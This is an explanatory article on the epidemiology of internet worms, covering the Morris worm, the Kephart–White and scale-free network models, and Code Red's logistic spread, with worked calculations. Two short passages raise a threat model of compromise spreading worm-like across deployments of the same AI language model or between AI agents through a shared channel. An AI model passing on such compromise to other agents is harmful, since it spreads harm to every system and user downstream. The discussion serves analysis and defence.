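# Internet worm epidemics in homogeneous host populations

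## What a computer worm is, and two meanings of a homogeneous population

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone having to run it or pass it on. Each new copy searches for more computers to infect, so the number of infected machines can grow much as cases do in a disease outbreak, and researchers use the mathematics of epidemics to describe this growth. How far and how fast a worm spreads depends a good deal on how alike the computers are. Security engineers and epidemiologists both use the word "homogeneous" for this likeness, but they mean different things by it, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

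### Hosts, vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A worm moves between hosts. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a host as a computer on a network that can use the network's services to exchange data with other systems. The name comes from the idea that a host "entertains" its users, not from parasites. Shirey leaves out printers and similar devices, but a printer with a processor and a network connection can in principle run a worm. It therefore makes more sense, when studying worms, to count every device that a worm could reach.

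The same glossary defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation, or operation and management. A program with no coding errors is therefore still vulnerable if its owner leaves the factory password in place. Shirey assumes that most systems have at least one vulnerability, but does not think this makes them too flawed to use. If an attack is easy and the system has a wide range of users, however, somebody will probably find the attack worth making.

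An exploit is input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The classic example is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an incoming message, and a message that is too long spills into adjacent memory, where the computer may treat the sender's data as instructions. According to *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), buffer overflows and related attacks made up roughly half of the major security flaws of the previous twenty years. An attacker writes an exploit for a particular flaw in a particular program, so it usually does nothing, or at worst causes a crash, on a host that runs different software.

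A patch is a change to installed software that corrects such a flaw or another fault, or adds a feature. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a US government guide, that installing a patch or a newer version is the only response that removes the flaw without also removing something the software does. A firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, only keeps attackers away from the flaw. Once a flaw becomes public, attackers are more likely to develop exploits for it, and the patch may still be days, weeks or months away. Even when a patch exists, the organisation may have to test it or wait for a scheduled outage before installing it. Weaver and colleagues describe installations that let patches pile up, then test and install them as a batch. These delays matter a great deal for worms, because the scanning worms that Weaver and colleagues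 had seen by 2003 had exploited only flaws that were already public and largely patched, or flaws on very small populations of machines.

### One turn of the cycle

Shirey distinguishes worms from viruses, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In Shirey's definitions, a virus inserts a copy of itself into another program and cannot run until somebody runs that program, whereas a worm runs independently and places a complete working version of itself on other hosts. Viruses spread more slowly because they depend on a person opening something. Paxson (2017), in *Malware*, a lecture for a computer security course at Berkeley, adds that copying in parallel makes fast spread possible, and that viruses do this too but usually need some user action at every step.

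Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between worms and other programs is blurry. They count programs that hide their spread inside traffic users already produce. They even include email attachments that a person has to open, which they class as worms with the slowest kind of activation.

A worm repeats a short cycle that begins with finding a target. The simplest method Paxson describes is to pick an Internet address at random and try to connect to it. Traditional addresses are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion of them, and most attempts reach nothing useful. Other worms take their targets from a list, such as the address book on the infected machine, and a few wait for victims to contact them.

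Next, the worm enters the host by a route called a vector, such as a flaw in a server program, an email, or a reused password. (In medicine, the word has a slightly different meaning, a carrier such as the mosquito that transmits malaria.) One worm can have several vectors, and closing one leaves the others open.

The worm then copies itself to the victim, either along with the exploit or over a second connection that the victim opens to fetch the rest. If the flaw is in a service that is always on, the copy starts running at once. If the worm can only leave a file on the disk, the copy may have to wait until the machine restarts or its user logs in. Once the new copy is running, both hosts search for more victims.

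A worm can spread using this loop alone, even if the rest of its code is missing or broken. Security researchers call the rest of the code the payload, which might steal data or attack a website. Weaver and colleagues found that having no payload, or one that did not work, was by far the most common case.

### Sharing software and mixing at random

To a security engineer, a homogeneous population is one in which many hosts run the same software and so have the same flaws. According to *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), one vulnerability can lead to the compromise of every computer running the vulnerable software. That software includes operating systems and libraries (ready-made components that programmers build into their own programs) as well as applications. Two machines that look different to their owners may therefore still be compromised by the same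 exploit. Weaver and colleagues say such monocultures arise because uniform machines are easier to administer, people learn the same skills, and some vendors behave like monopolists. Diverse software does not guarantee safety, since the replacement programs may have worse flaws than the original.

In epidemic models, "homogeneous" refers to contact. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, describe homogeneous mixing as the assumption that all members of a population are equally likely to come into contact with one another. "Random mixing" is a less confusing name. Modellers like the assumption because it lets them count the infected without tracking who is next to whom.

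Real populations seldom mix uniformly. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) reviews a large body of work showing that real networks tend to have a few hubs with very many links, while the vast majority of members have few. Modellers can get closer to this by dividing a population into regions or households, but the mixing inside each unit is then still uniform, as *Accounting for contact network uncertainty in epidemic inferences with Approximate Bayesian Computation* notes.

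Computer epidemics are unusual because the worm's search method determines which hosts come into contact. A worm that picks addresses at random comes close to random mixing, closer than any human disease does. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) assumes random mixing in its model of a worm whose copies choose targets completely at random, but notes that firewalls can undermine this assumption by shielding some addresses from others. A worm that finds its targets in address books instead spreads through a network of acquaintances.

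Calculations in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* suggest that in a network of email address books, immunising the roughly 10 percent of members with the most links would be enough to prevent an epidemic. In a network built from actual email traffic, the figure was about 87 percent. An email worm could follow either network, depending on where on the machine it looks for addresses.

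So a population can be homogeneous in one sense and not in the other. Suppose every computer in a company runs the same mail program and a worm spreads only through address books. The software is uniform, but the worm may circulate in the sales department for some time before it reaches the warehouse, because few people in sales write to anyone there. Now suppose a worm picks addresses at random on a network where one host in ten runs the program it can exploit. Contact is random, but about nine attempts in ten fail because they reach hosts that don't run that program.

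An epidemic model of a worm normally counts only the hosts that have the flaw, so every host in the model is susceptible by construction. Homogeneity in the security sense still affects the model through its inputs, such as the number of hosts counted.

### Four quantities and a network of 1,000 hosts

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 hosts, each host has its own address and none is behind a firewall. In one version of the network 100 hosts share a flaw, and in the other 500 do. A worm that exploits this flaw starts on one host, and every infected host tries four addresses an hour, chosen at random from the 1,000.

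The susceptible population, N, is the number of hosts that have the vulnerability and that the worm can reach, here 100 or 500. The worm can infect at most N hosts. Attempts to infect the remaining hosts have no effect.

The infection rate, K, is the number of new hosts that one infected host compromises per hour at the start of the outbreak. About one attempt in ten succeeds in the first version and about one in two in the second, so K is 0.4 in the first and 2 in the second. Paxson does the same calculation with more realistic figures. If an infected host makes 250 attempts per unit of time and 2 percent of Internet addresses run a vulnerable server, the rate is 5. The rate falls as the worm spreads. When half of the vulnerable hosts are infected, half of the attempts that would have succeeded at the start reach hosts that already have the worm. The number of infected hosts therefore follows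 the S-shaped curve of the logistic equation.

The removal rate, γ (the Greek letter gamma), is the share of infected hosts that stop spreading the worm each hour. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* counts a host as removed when somebody patches it, a quarantine system disconnects it, or the worm stops by itself. If staff clean and patch half of the infected hosts every hour, so that the worm cannot return, γ is 0.5. According to Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, the average infectious period is one divided by γ, which is two hours in this example.

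The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects before it is removed. In this simple setting, R0 = K/γ.

| | 100 hosts share the flaw | 500 hosts share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible population, N | 100 | 500 |
| Early attempts that succeed | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 2 |
| Infection rate, K | 0.4 per hour | 2 per hour |
| Removal rate, γ | 0.5 per hour | 0.5 per hour |
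| Reproduction number, R0 | 0.8 | 4 |

With R0 at 0.8, the first host infects 0.8 others on average, those infect 0.64, and so on, for a total of about five hosts, counting the first. With R0 at 4, one host leads to 4, then 16, then 64, until vulnerable hosts become scarce. The epidemic threshold is R0 = 1, so only the second network has an epidemic, even though the worm is the same in both and the staff work equally hard. These figures are averages, and chance matters while only a few hosts are infected, since the staff might clean the first one before it infects any others.

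The larger shared fraction raises the number of hosts that the worm can infect from 100 to 500 and makes each random attempt five times as likely to succeed. Without any cleaning, about 3 hosts would have the worm after three hours in the first network and about 27 in the second. Staniford and colleagues expected worm authors to concentrate on "highly homogeneous, highly deployed services" because their worms would spread faster and infect more hosts.

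A worm's initial speed depends on the fraction of hosts that are vulnerable, while the number of vulnerable hosts limits how many it can infect, however it searches for them. On a network of 10,000 hosts of which 1,000 have the flaw, one attempt in ten succeeds, as before, and K is still 0.4, but ten times as many hosts are at risk. The fraction affects speed only if the worm searches at random. A worm with a good list of vulnerable hosts wastes few attempts, even if those hosts are rare. Weaver and colleagues give the example of online games, where a public directory of active servers could let a worm spread quickly through a fairly small population.

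R0 is easy to misread. Delamater and colleagues stress that it measures how many new cases each case causes, not how quickly. A worm with K at 0.4 per hour on a network that removes only a tenth of the infected hosts each hour also has an R0 of 4, but it spreads far more slowly than the one in the table. R0 is also not a fixed property of the thing that spreads. Published estimates for measles range from 3.7 to 203.3, depending on where and how people live and on the model used. A worm's R0 similarly depends on the software on the network, which is why the same program has an R0 of 0.8 in one column of the table and 4 in the other.

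If owners patch 375 of the 500 vulnerable hosts before the worm arrives, 125 remain, one attempt in eight succeeds, and each infected host infects one other on average. Epidemiologists would say that the effective reproduction number has fallen to 1 while R0 is still 4, because R0 is defined for a population in which nobody is immune. Someone who counts only unpatched hosts in N would describe the same spread by saying that R0 itself is now 1.

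All of this assumes that infected hosts infect others. An attacker who tries the exploit on every address from a single machine can compromise all 500 hosts with K at zero. The losses are then just as large, but there is no epidemic to model. Many organisations now run separate deployments of the same few AI language models, and a flaw in one of those models may be present in every deployment of that model. Could an attack using such a flaw spread from one deployment to the next, as a worm does, or would attackers exploit many deployments at once without using any of them to compromise another?

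## The Morris worm and the first epidemic models, 1988 to 2001

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began copying itself across the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers at universities, companies and government agencies. Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written it. By the next morning copies were running at Berkeley, MIT, Princeton and many other research centres, and some machines were running so many copies that they could do little else. The program destroyed no data. The worm spread without any help from users, though several early accounts call it a virus.

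### Four ways in, two kinds of machine

GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists four methods of attack. Two of them used flaws in programs that came with Berkeley Unix, the University of California, Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. The mail program, sendmail, had a debugging option that let a remote sender address a message to a command instead of a person, and the receiving computer would run it. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, report that several people had told Berkeley that this option was on by default. It was still on in later releases from Berkeley and from the workstation maker Sun Microsystems. The other flaw was a buffer overflow in finger, a service that gave out users' names and telephone numbers.

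The remaining two methods did not rely on programming errors. Any user of a Unix machine could read its file of encrypted passwords, so the worm encrypted likely guesses and looked for matches. It tried variations on each user's name, then a list of 432 words, then the machine's own spelling dictionary. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that, according to some sites, this broke more than half of their passwords. With a correct password, the worm could try other machines where the same person had an account. It also used lists of "trusted" machines, which let people move between computers without typing a password. GAO says these lists helped it spread quickly inside local networks.

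The worm reinfected machines at Purdue University after staff had patched the mail program, because its other routes of entry were still open.

Whichever of its four routes it used, the worm could infect only two kinds of computer, Sun-3 workstations and Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX machines, running Berkeley Unix or a close relative. It carried one compiled version for each and tried both without checking what the target was. Neither would run on other hardware, though the attempt still used some processing time. The finger attack worked only on a VAX, and on a Sun it crashed the finger service. Spafford thinks a working Sun version of this attack would have taken only hours to write, and he could not say why Morris left it out.

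The worm found most of its targets by collecting host names from files on each machine it entered. It first attacked gateways, the machines that join one network to another. It also contained code for guessing addresses on neighbouring networks. When the MIT group ran the worm in a test network, Eichin and Rochlis never saw it attack a guessed address, and they doubt that this part of the code worked.

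None of this slowed the worm much. Spafford's chronology begins at Cornell at about 5 p.m. Eastern time. The worm reached Stanford by 9 p.m., Berkeley about an hour later and the University of Utah just before midnight.

### The rule that was supposed to stop copies piling up

A new copy of the worm normally checked whether another was already running on the same host. If so, a random draw decided which of the two would stop. This failed in several ways. One copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely, perhaps so that administrators couldn't stop the worm by running a fake copy that always won the draw. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of each other could fail to detect each other. A copy that lost the draw didn't stop until it had done much more password guessing. The check also had a time limit, which busy machines often exceeded, so the machines with the most copies were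 the least able to get rid of them.

Administrators saw the result in the load average, the number of processes waiting for their turn to run. It was usually below 10 on a gateway at night. At Utah it reached about 100 within an hour or so of infection, and Princeton's main machine crashed at a load of 68. Spafford's machines were so slow on Thursday morning that he could not read his email, which included a warning about the worm. He assumed a hardware fault and asked for a restart.

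Each copy worked through its targets in a different random order, so a host with many copies also spread the worm faster. Eichin and Rochlis conclude that people noticed the worm because it spread much faster than its author expected. In an epidemic model, reinfection raised the infection rate K and probably the removal rate γ too, since a machine that had stopped responding was hard to overlook. Simple models omit these effects because they count a host as either infected or not, however many copies it runs. By Friday evening, two days after the release, most sites had removed the worm.

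### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a number based on a guess. When a Boston television crew visited MIT on the Thursday evening, two staff members said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 percent a "pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied it to the whole Internet. Some explained how they had arrived at 6,000, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least that many machines.

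GAO found no official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. It also objected to extrapolating from MIT, because other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines. At one centre of the research institute SRI, the worm infected between a third and a half of more than 120 machines. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 infection attempts in twelve hours but had no susceptible machines.

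A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's statement that the worm affected less than 5 percent of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. But according to one report from Stanford, the worm infected most of the campus's Unix machines. The report gave a figure of about 2,500 "boxes". If that was the number of Unix machines, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections, and the bottom of the Harvard range looks too low. It seems safe to say that the worm infected more than 1,000 machines, and 6,000 is better read as a high estimate than as a count.

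### Was uniform software to blame?

Even 6,000 machines would have been only a tenth of the Internet. A Berkeley researcher estimated for GAO that about three-quarters of hosts ran some version of Unix, so most Unix machines were not infected either. Many had incompatible hardware, and others had the right hardware but slightly different software. Ultrix, Digital's own Unix for the VAX, had no finger service in its production releases, and the release then current had the mail program's debugging option switched off. Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, had also deliberately switched that option off. The worm infected several private workstations and development machines there, but none of the production servers.

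Eichin and Rochlis drew the lesson that "Diversity is good". They pointed out that most machines were never in danger, even though the worm attacked the most widespread operating system on its two most popular types of machine. They compared this variety of systems with genetic diversity in biology. Spafford, however, thought that promoting a diversity of incompatible software would be the wrong reaction, because it would not stop a determined attacker and would shrink the pool of people able to fight the next attack. Researchers across the country had analyzed the worm within two days because they all knew the same system and could exchange code.

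These two arguments concern different quantities. Variety reduces the number of susceptible hosts, N, and also reduces K if the worm wastes attempts on the wrong machines. Shared expertise raises γ. Both effects were visible in 1988, but the benefit of shared expertise was uneven. Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures within twelve hours, and Eichin and Rochlis observe that every site that made quick progress had the Unix source code. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting advice and had trouble telling which fix to trust. According to users whom GAO interviewed, several vendors had still not supplied patches more than a month later. Spafford's argument therefore holds best for universities with their own Unix programmers, because owners who depended on a vendor had the same flaws but little of the expertise.

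### A model in which cured machines can catch it again

At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm entered one Sun workstation through a guest account with a weak password and spread to every host there. The staff tried for some time to remove it, but their machines kept reinfecting one another, because a cleaned host is immediately susceptible again unless its security holes are also fixed.

IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White included this possibility in one of the first epidemic models of computer viruses, which they presented in 1991. They were mainly concerned with viruses that people passed between personal computers on floppy disks. In its simplest form, the model assumes random mixing and has one variable, i, the fraction of susceptible machines that have the virus.

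Only the fraction 1 − i of an infected machine's contacts reach clean machines, so new infections arise at the rate K i(1 − i). Owners meanwhile cure infected machines at the rate γi. The difference between the two is the change in i:

di/dt = K i(1 − i) − γi

The infected fraction stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. One way for that to happen is i = 0, with no virus left. The other is K(1 − i) = γ, which gives

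i = 1 − γ/K

This makes sense only if K is greater than γ, because the infected fraction cannot be negative. The epidemic threshold is therefore K/γ = 1. Above it, the virus settles at a steady level where cures and new infections balance, and below it, the virus disappears. The threshold is the same as in the earlier example where staff patched hosts as they cleaned them, but in that case the worm eventually runs out of susceptible hosts. If cure brings no immunity, a virus above the threshold can persist indefinitely.

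Suppose 1,000 office PCs are susceptible and each infected PC initially infects 0.5 others a week. If owners cure a quarter of the infected PCs each week, K/γ is 2 and the steady level is 1 − 0.25/0.5, or half of the PCs. At that level, the 500 infected PCs would infect 250 more in a week if all their contacts were clean, but half of the contacts already have the virus, so they infect only 125. Owners cure 125 in the same week, so the total stays at 500.

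Now suppose the company buys anti-virus software and the cure rate rises to 0.625 a week, so K/γ is 0.8. With 100 PCs infected, the virus spreads to 45 more PCs a week and is removed from about 62. Once only a few PCs are infected, their number halves roughly every five and a half weeks. The virus dies out because owners remove it a little faster than it spreads. They don't have to find every copy or cure machines instantly.

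The equation leaves out chance, which still matters at the start. When K/γ is 2, an outbreak that starts on one PC has a 50% probability of dying out early.

### Why most disk viruses stayed rare

By the early 1990s people had written hundreds of PC viruses, and alarming forecasts were common. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White checked these forecasts against records from a large international population of PC users, which they considered typical of big companies with anti-virus software and central reporting. Only 15 to 20 percent of the viruses in IBM's collection had turned up in a real incident in that population, and most of those had turned up once or twice. Two viruses, Stoned and Jerusalem, caused 34 percent of incidents in 1991.

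The incidents were also small. Kephart and White counted an incident each time a virus entered an organisation from outside, and measured its size by the number of PCs infected before staff cleaned up. The average fell from 3.4 PCs when the organisations were first introducing their defences to 1.6 in 1991, and the share of incidents with more than five PCs fell from 12 percent to 2.5 percent. Viruses kept arriving from outside, but Kephart and White concluded that these organisations were below the epidemic threshold. They also concluded that viruses that were holding steady or becoming more common in the world at large must be above the threshold there.

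When R0 is below 1, an outbreak that starts on one PC reaches an average of 1/(1 − R0) PCs. By this rough calculation, an average of 3.4 PCs implies an R0 of about 0.7, and an average of 1.6 implies about 0.4. The true values were probably somewhat higher, because the averages include incidents in which staff caught an infected disk before it reached any PC.

The threshold accounts well for viruses that never got going and for small outbreaks in companies that responded quickly, but less well for the successful viruses. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, found that even these spread far more slowly than the exponential growth some people had predicted. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the slow growth to localised exchange of software. People swap disks with a few colleagues rather than with random PC owners around the world,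 so a virus soon reaches machines that already have it.

### Networks with no threshold

Eight years later, the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied the same puzzle with more data, using records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. Most viruses vanished within two months. The survivors had characteristic lifetimes of about 14 months for some types and 6 to 9 months for others, although anti-virus software could usually deal with a new virus within days or weeks. Yet these long-lived viruses infected only a tiny fraction of computers.

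The Kephart and White equation can produce that combination, but only by coincidence. For a virus to persist on 1 percent of machines, K/γ has to be about 1.01, and for 0.1 percent, about 1.001. One virus might happen to be that close to the threshold, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani dropped the assumption that everyone has a similar number of contacts. They used a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have far more links than most members. The share of members with k links is proportional to k^−γ. If γ is 3, members with 20 links are one-eighth as common as members with 10. Measurements of the Internet and the web had given γ values of about 2.5.

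They kept the rule that cured machines become susceptible again, and let the virus travel only along links. Its strength is λ (lambda), the infection rate along one link divided by the cure rate. The threshold follows from two observations about the early stage of an outbreak, when few machines have the virus:

1. A machine with k links has k chances to catch the virus, so its probability of being infected is about λkΘ, where Θ (theta) is the probability that a given link leads to an infected machine.
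2. A link is more likely to lead to a machine that has many links. A machine with 100 links is at the end of ten times as many links as a machine with 10. To find Θ, each machine therefore has to count in proportion to k.

Multiplying λkΘ by k and averaging gives λΘ times the mean of k². Dividing by the mean of k turns the weights into probabilities. The virus can maintain itself only if the result is at least as large as the Θ that went in, and Θ then cancels out. The threshold is

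λ = (mean number of links) / (mean squared number of links)

The square appears because links count twice. A well-connected machine is more likely to catch the virus and also passes it to more machines.

If every machine has the same number of links, k, the formula reduces to 1/k, and the condition for an epidemic is λk > 1, which is again the Kephart and White threshold. If each machine has ten links, a virus needs to average only slightly more than 0.1 infections per link before a cure to cause an epidemic. Wang and Saxena (2026) similarly calculate in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that one compromised AI agent can start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read.

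The epidemic threshold can be much lower when some machines have far more links than others. If 1,000 machines have five links each, the mean number of links is 5, the mean square is 25 and the threshold is 0.2. If 990 of them have four links each and the other ten have 104 each, the mean is still 5, but the mean square is 124 and the threshold drops to 0.04. A virus with λ at 0.1 dies out on the even network but can persist on the uneven one.

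In a scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, the largest hubs keep growing as the network grows. The mean number of links levels off, but the mean square grows without limit, so the threshold approaches zero. On an infinitely large network like this, any virus could persist, however weak. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani find the ordinary threshold on networks without very large hubs. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, an epidemic behaves as it does on a homogeneous network only if the exponent is above 4.

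Real networks are finite, so they do have a threshold, and it can fall quite slowly as the network grows. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks with an exponent of 3 and an average of six links per machine, the largest with 8.5 million machines. For such networks, the formula gives a threshold of roughly 0.1 at 1,000 machines and 0.04 at 8.5 million. If every machine had exactly six links, the threshold would be 0.17 at any size.

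Without a threshold, even a weak virus can persist, but it infects very few machines. On the same type of network, in the large-size limit, their approximation gives an infection level of about 7 percent at λ = 0.1 and only about a quarter of a percent at λ = 0.05. A weak virus survives around the hubs and infects few other machines. This matches the data on long-lived, rare viruses without requiring K/γ to be just above 1.

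### An objection from August 2001

The weak point in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's argument is the choice of network. An email virus goes to the people in an address book, whatever cables and routers lie between, but they argued that it travels over links shaped like the Internet's because email travels over the Internet. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, took a more direct approach and mapped the address books at a large computer installation.

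A worm that picks addresses at random does not spread through address books. Code Red was spreading at random among Microsoft web servers in the summer of 2001 when a security website cited the scale-free result to explain why even slow worms could spread so widely. Roessler (2001) replied that the result did not apply, in a message to a security mailing list on 7 August titled *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*. The Internet's wiring may well be scale-free, but any server with Code Red could infect any other vulnerable server directly, so for this worm every susceptible host was linked to every other.

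Later theory supports him. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that an outbreak from a few hosts stays small if the cure rate γ divided by the infection rate per link is larger than the network's spectral radius, a number that measures how strongly its links can amplify an infection. If all N hosts are linked to one another, the spectral radius is N − 1. A random scanner spreads its infection rate K over all of those links, so the rate per link is about K/N. The outbreak therefore stays small if K/γ is below about 1. This threshold doesn't depend on hubs and is the same as in the random-mixing model.

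Roessler allowed that the scale-free model might suit older viruses and possibly the Morris worm of 1988. The worm's behavior gives this some support, because it took its targets from lists on each host and attacked gateways first. A gateway that appeared in many lists was a natural hub, but it could pass the worm on only if it was a Sun or a VAX running the right software. MIT's network routers ran the institute's own software instead of Unix, so the worm could not infect them.

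## Code Red and the logistic model, July to August 2001

Code Red, the worm in Roessler's objection, attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Its spread came much closer to random mixing than the Morris worm's did. Several groups were logging stray Internet traffic at the time, and their records let modellers check a simple epidemic equation against a real worm.

### The flaw and a first version that hardly spread

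IIS came with a component that handled requests to the Windows indexing service and contained a buffer overflow. Microsoft (2001) explained in a security bulletin that the overflow happened before the server checked whether the visitor had permission to use the service. The service didn't have to be running, so servers whose owners had never used indexing were also vulnerable. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, so a computer could have the flaw without its owner having decided to run a web server.

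Microsoft published the bulletin on 18 June 2001, more than three weeks before the worm appeared. Older Windows NT servers running IIS also had the flaw, but Code Red could not infect them because its exploit relied on a memory address that was valid only under Windows 2000 (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002, *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*).

The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 or 13 July. Each copy ran 99 threads, strands of the program that work in parallel, and each thread tried one address after another from a random number generator. Such a generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. The worm's author had used fixed seeds, so every infected host worked through the same 99 lists of addresses.

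If the first infected host finds a vulnerable machine at position 12,000 on one of the lists, the new copy starts again at position 1 and retries addresses that the first host has already tried. It never reaches an untried address unless it runs faster than the first host. The host furthest down the list therefore sets the rate of new infections, however many copies are running, and growth is linear instead of exponential. At the speed researchers later estimated for the corrected worm, this comes to only about 43 new hosts a day.

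The corrected version, with a different seed for each copy, began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July.

### Counting infected hosts from unused addresses

Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, tracked the outbreak for CAIDA, an Internet measurement group in San Diego. They monitored a network containing 1/256 of all Internet addresses and two smaller networks of 65,536 addresses each. They looked only at web page requests sent to addresses with no computer, and counted a host as infected once it had tried at least two such addresses.

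A host that tries six random addresses a second hits the large network after about 43 seconds on average, so the count lagged only slightly behind the worm's spread. With only one of the small networks, the average delay would have been about three hours.

CAIDA counted 359,104 infected hosts in less than 14 hours, with a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute. At midnight UTC the worm stopped spreading, as programmed, and began flooding the White House website with traffic. Moore and Shannon (2001) note in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that the flood was trivially easy to defeat because the worm targeted a fixed IP address.

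The data are least reliable for the period of fastest growth. At 16:30 UTC a filter meant to relieve congestion cut off CAIDA's main monitor, and the team had to use sampled records, with a half-hour gap soon afterwards. Address counts are also an imperfect measure of the number of infected computers, because many providers give a customer a new address from time to time. This matters little over one day, but between 2 and 16 August CAIDA saw two million infected addresses, of which no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period.

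Most of the infected machines that CAIDA could identify were on home broadband or dial-up lines. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell as offices closed, although companies normally leave web servers on overnight. Moore and colleagues suspected that many were office PCs whose users did not know they were running a web server.

### The random constant spread model

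Staniford and colleagues modelled the outbreak with a fixed population of N vulnerable hosts, of which a fraction a has the worm at time t. Each infected host initially compromises K others an hour. They called this the random constant spread model, because targets are random and K does not change. The infected share grows as in the Kephart and White equation, but without the term for cures:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

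To solve this equation, divide both sides by a(1 − a) and use the fact that 1/[a(1 − a)] = 1/a + 1/(1 − a). Integrating gives

ln[a/(1 − a)] = K(t − T)

where T is a constant of integration. Solving for a gives the logistic curve:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the time when half of the vulnerable hosts are infected (a = 1/2). The ratio of infected to clean hosts, a/(1 − a), grows by the same factor every hour throughout the epidemic, but the number of infected hosts grows exponentially only while nearly all vulnerable hosts are still clean.

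Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to hourly counts of connection attempts at the Chemical Abstracts Service, a scientific information provider. They used attempts instead of the number of different attackers because a newly infected host can take hours to reach any one small network. The best match was K = 1.8 per hour and T = 11.9, or 11:54 a.m. US Central time, which is 16:54 UTC. With N set to CAIDA's count of 359,000, the fitted curve gives these figures:

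| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Share infected | Hosts infected |
|---|---|---|
| 12:54 | 0.07% | 270 |
| 13:54 | 0.4% | 1,600 |
| 14:54 | 2.7% | 9,500 |
| 15:54 | 14% | 51,000 |
| 16:54 | 50% | 180,000 |
| 17:54 | 86% | 308,000 |
| 18:54 | 97% | 349,000 |

Each infected host finds only 1.8 vulnerable hosts an hour, but the number of infected hosts grows about sixfold in each of the first hours because every new copy of the worm starts searching immediately.

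CAIDA's researchers fitted the same equation to their own counts and got K = 1.6, with the halfway point at 16:00 UTC. The logistic curve is steepest at the halfway point, where it adds NK/4 hosts an hour. With CAIDA's values, that is 2,400 a minute, not far from the roughly 2,000 a minute the team recorded just before it lost its main monitor.

### Why a more common flaw makes a faster worm

Staniford and colleagues observe that the speed of the outbreak depends only on K "and not at all on the number of machines". That is true of the equation, but for a worm that scans at random, K itself depends on N, as in the earlier network of 1,000 hosts. On the whole Internet, with its 2^32 addresses, a random attempt reaches a vulnerable host with probability N/2^32. If each infected host makes r attempts an hour, then

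K = rN / 2^32

Moore, Shannon and colleagues use this relation in *Internet Quarantine* and note that a change in N has the same effect as a proportional change in r. A worm that scans half as fast through twice as many vulnerable hosts infects the same share of them in the same time. Staniford and colleagues tested their model on a simulated worm with 300,000 vulnerable hosts and 10 scans a second. The formula predicts K = 2.5, and the simulation matched a curve with K = 2.6.

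Suppose twice as many computers had been open to Code Red, 718,000 instead of 359,000. K would then have been 3.6. A worm that starts on one host needs roughly ln(N)/K hours to reach half the population, which is 7.1 hours for the smaller population and 3.7 for the larger. The worm would have infected twice as many machines in about half the time. (On the real 19 July, about seven hours passed between the first sightings and the halfway point of the fitted curve.)

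The relation also gives the scan rate. With K at 1.8 and N at 359,000, each host must have tried about 21,500 addresses an hour, or about 360 a minute. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003) make the same calculation in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* and get 358 a minute.

The worm's design makes this plausible. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that each Code Red thread had to get a reply from its target or time out before it could try another address. The timeout was 21 seconds, so 99 threads that never got a reply would together try 4.7 addresses a second. Quick replies would raise the rate somewhat.

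But CAIDA observed roughly 11 probes a second from each host, which would have made K 3.3, far above either fit. Some of these probes may have been repeats, since a computer normally resends a connection request that gets no answer, and repeats do not help a worm find new hosts.

### A doubling time of 23 minutes or 37?

An exponentially growing worm doubles in number every ln(2)/K hours, which is 23 minutes for K = 1.8 and 26 minutes for CAIDA's 1.6. *Inside the Slammer Worm* was co-written by the people who made both fits, but it gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, without a derivation. That would require K to be about 1.1.

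The figure may come from confusing the doubling time with 1/K, the time in which an exponentially growing population multiplies by e, about 2.7. For K = 1.6, 1/K is 37.5 minutes, which is close to the figure, but nobody seems to have confirmed this explanation. The second outbreak in August does not account for the figure, because its doubling time was about an hour. For 19 July, 23 to 26 minutes is the better estimate of the doubling time.

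### The return on 1 August

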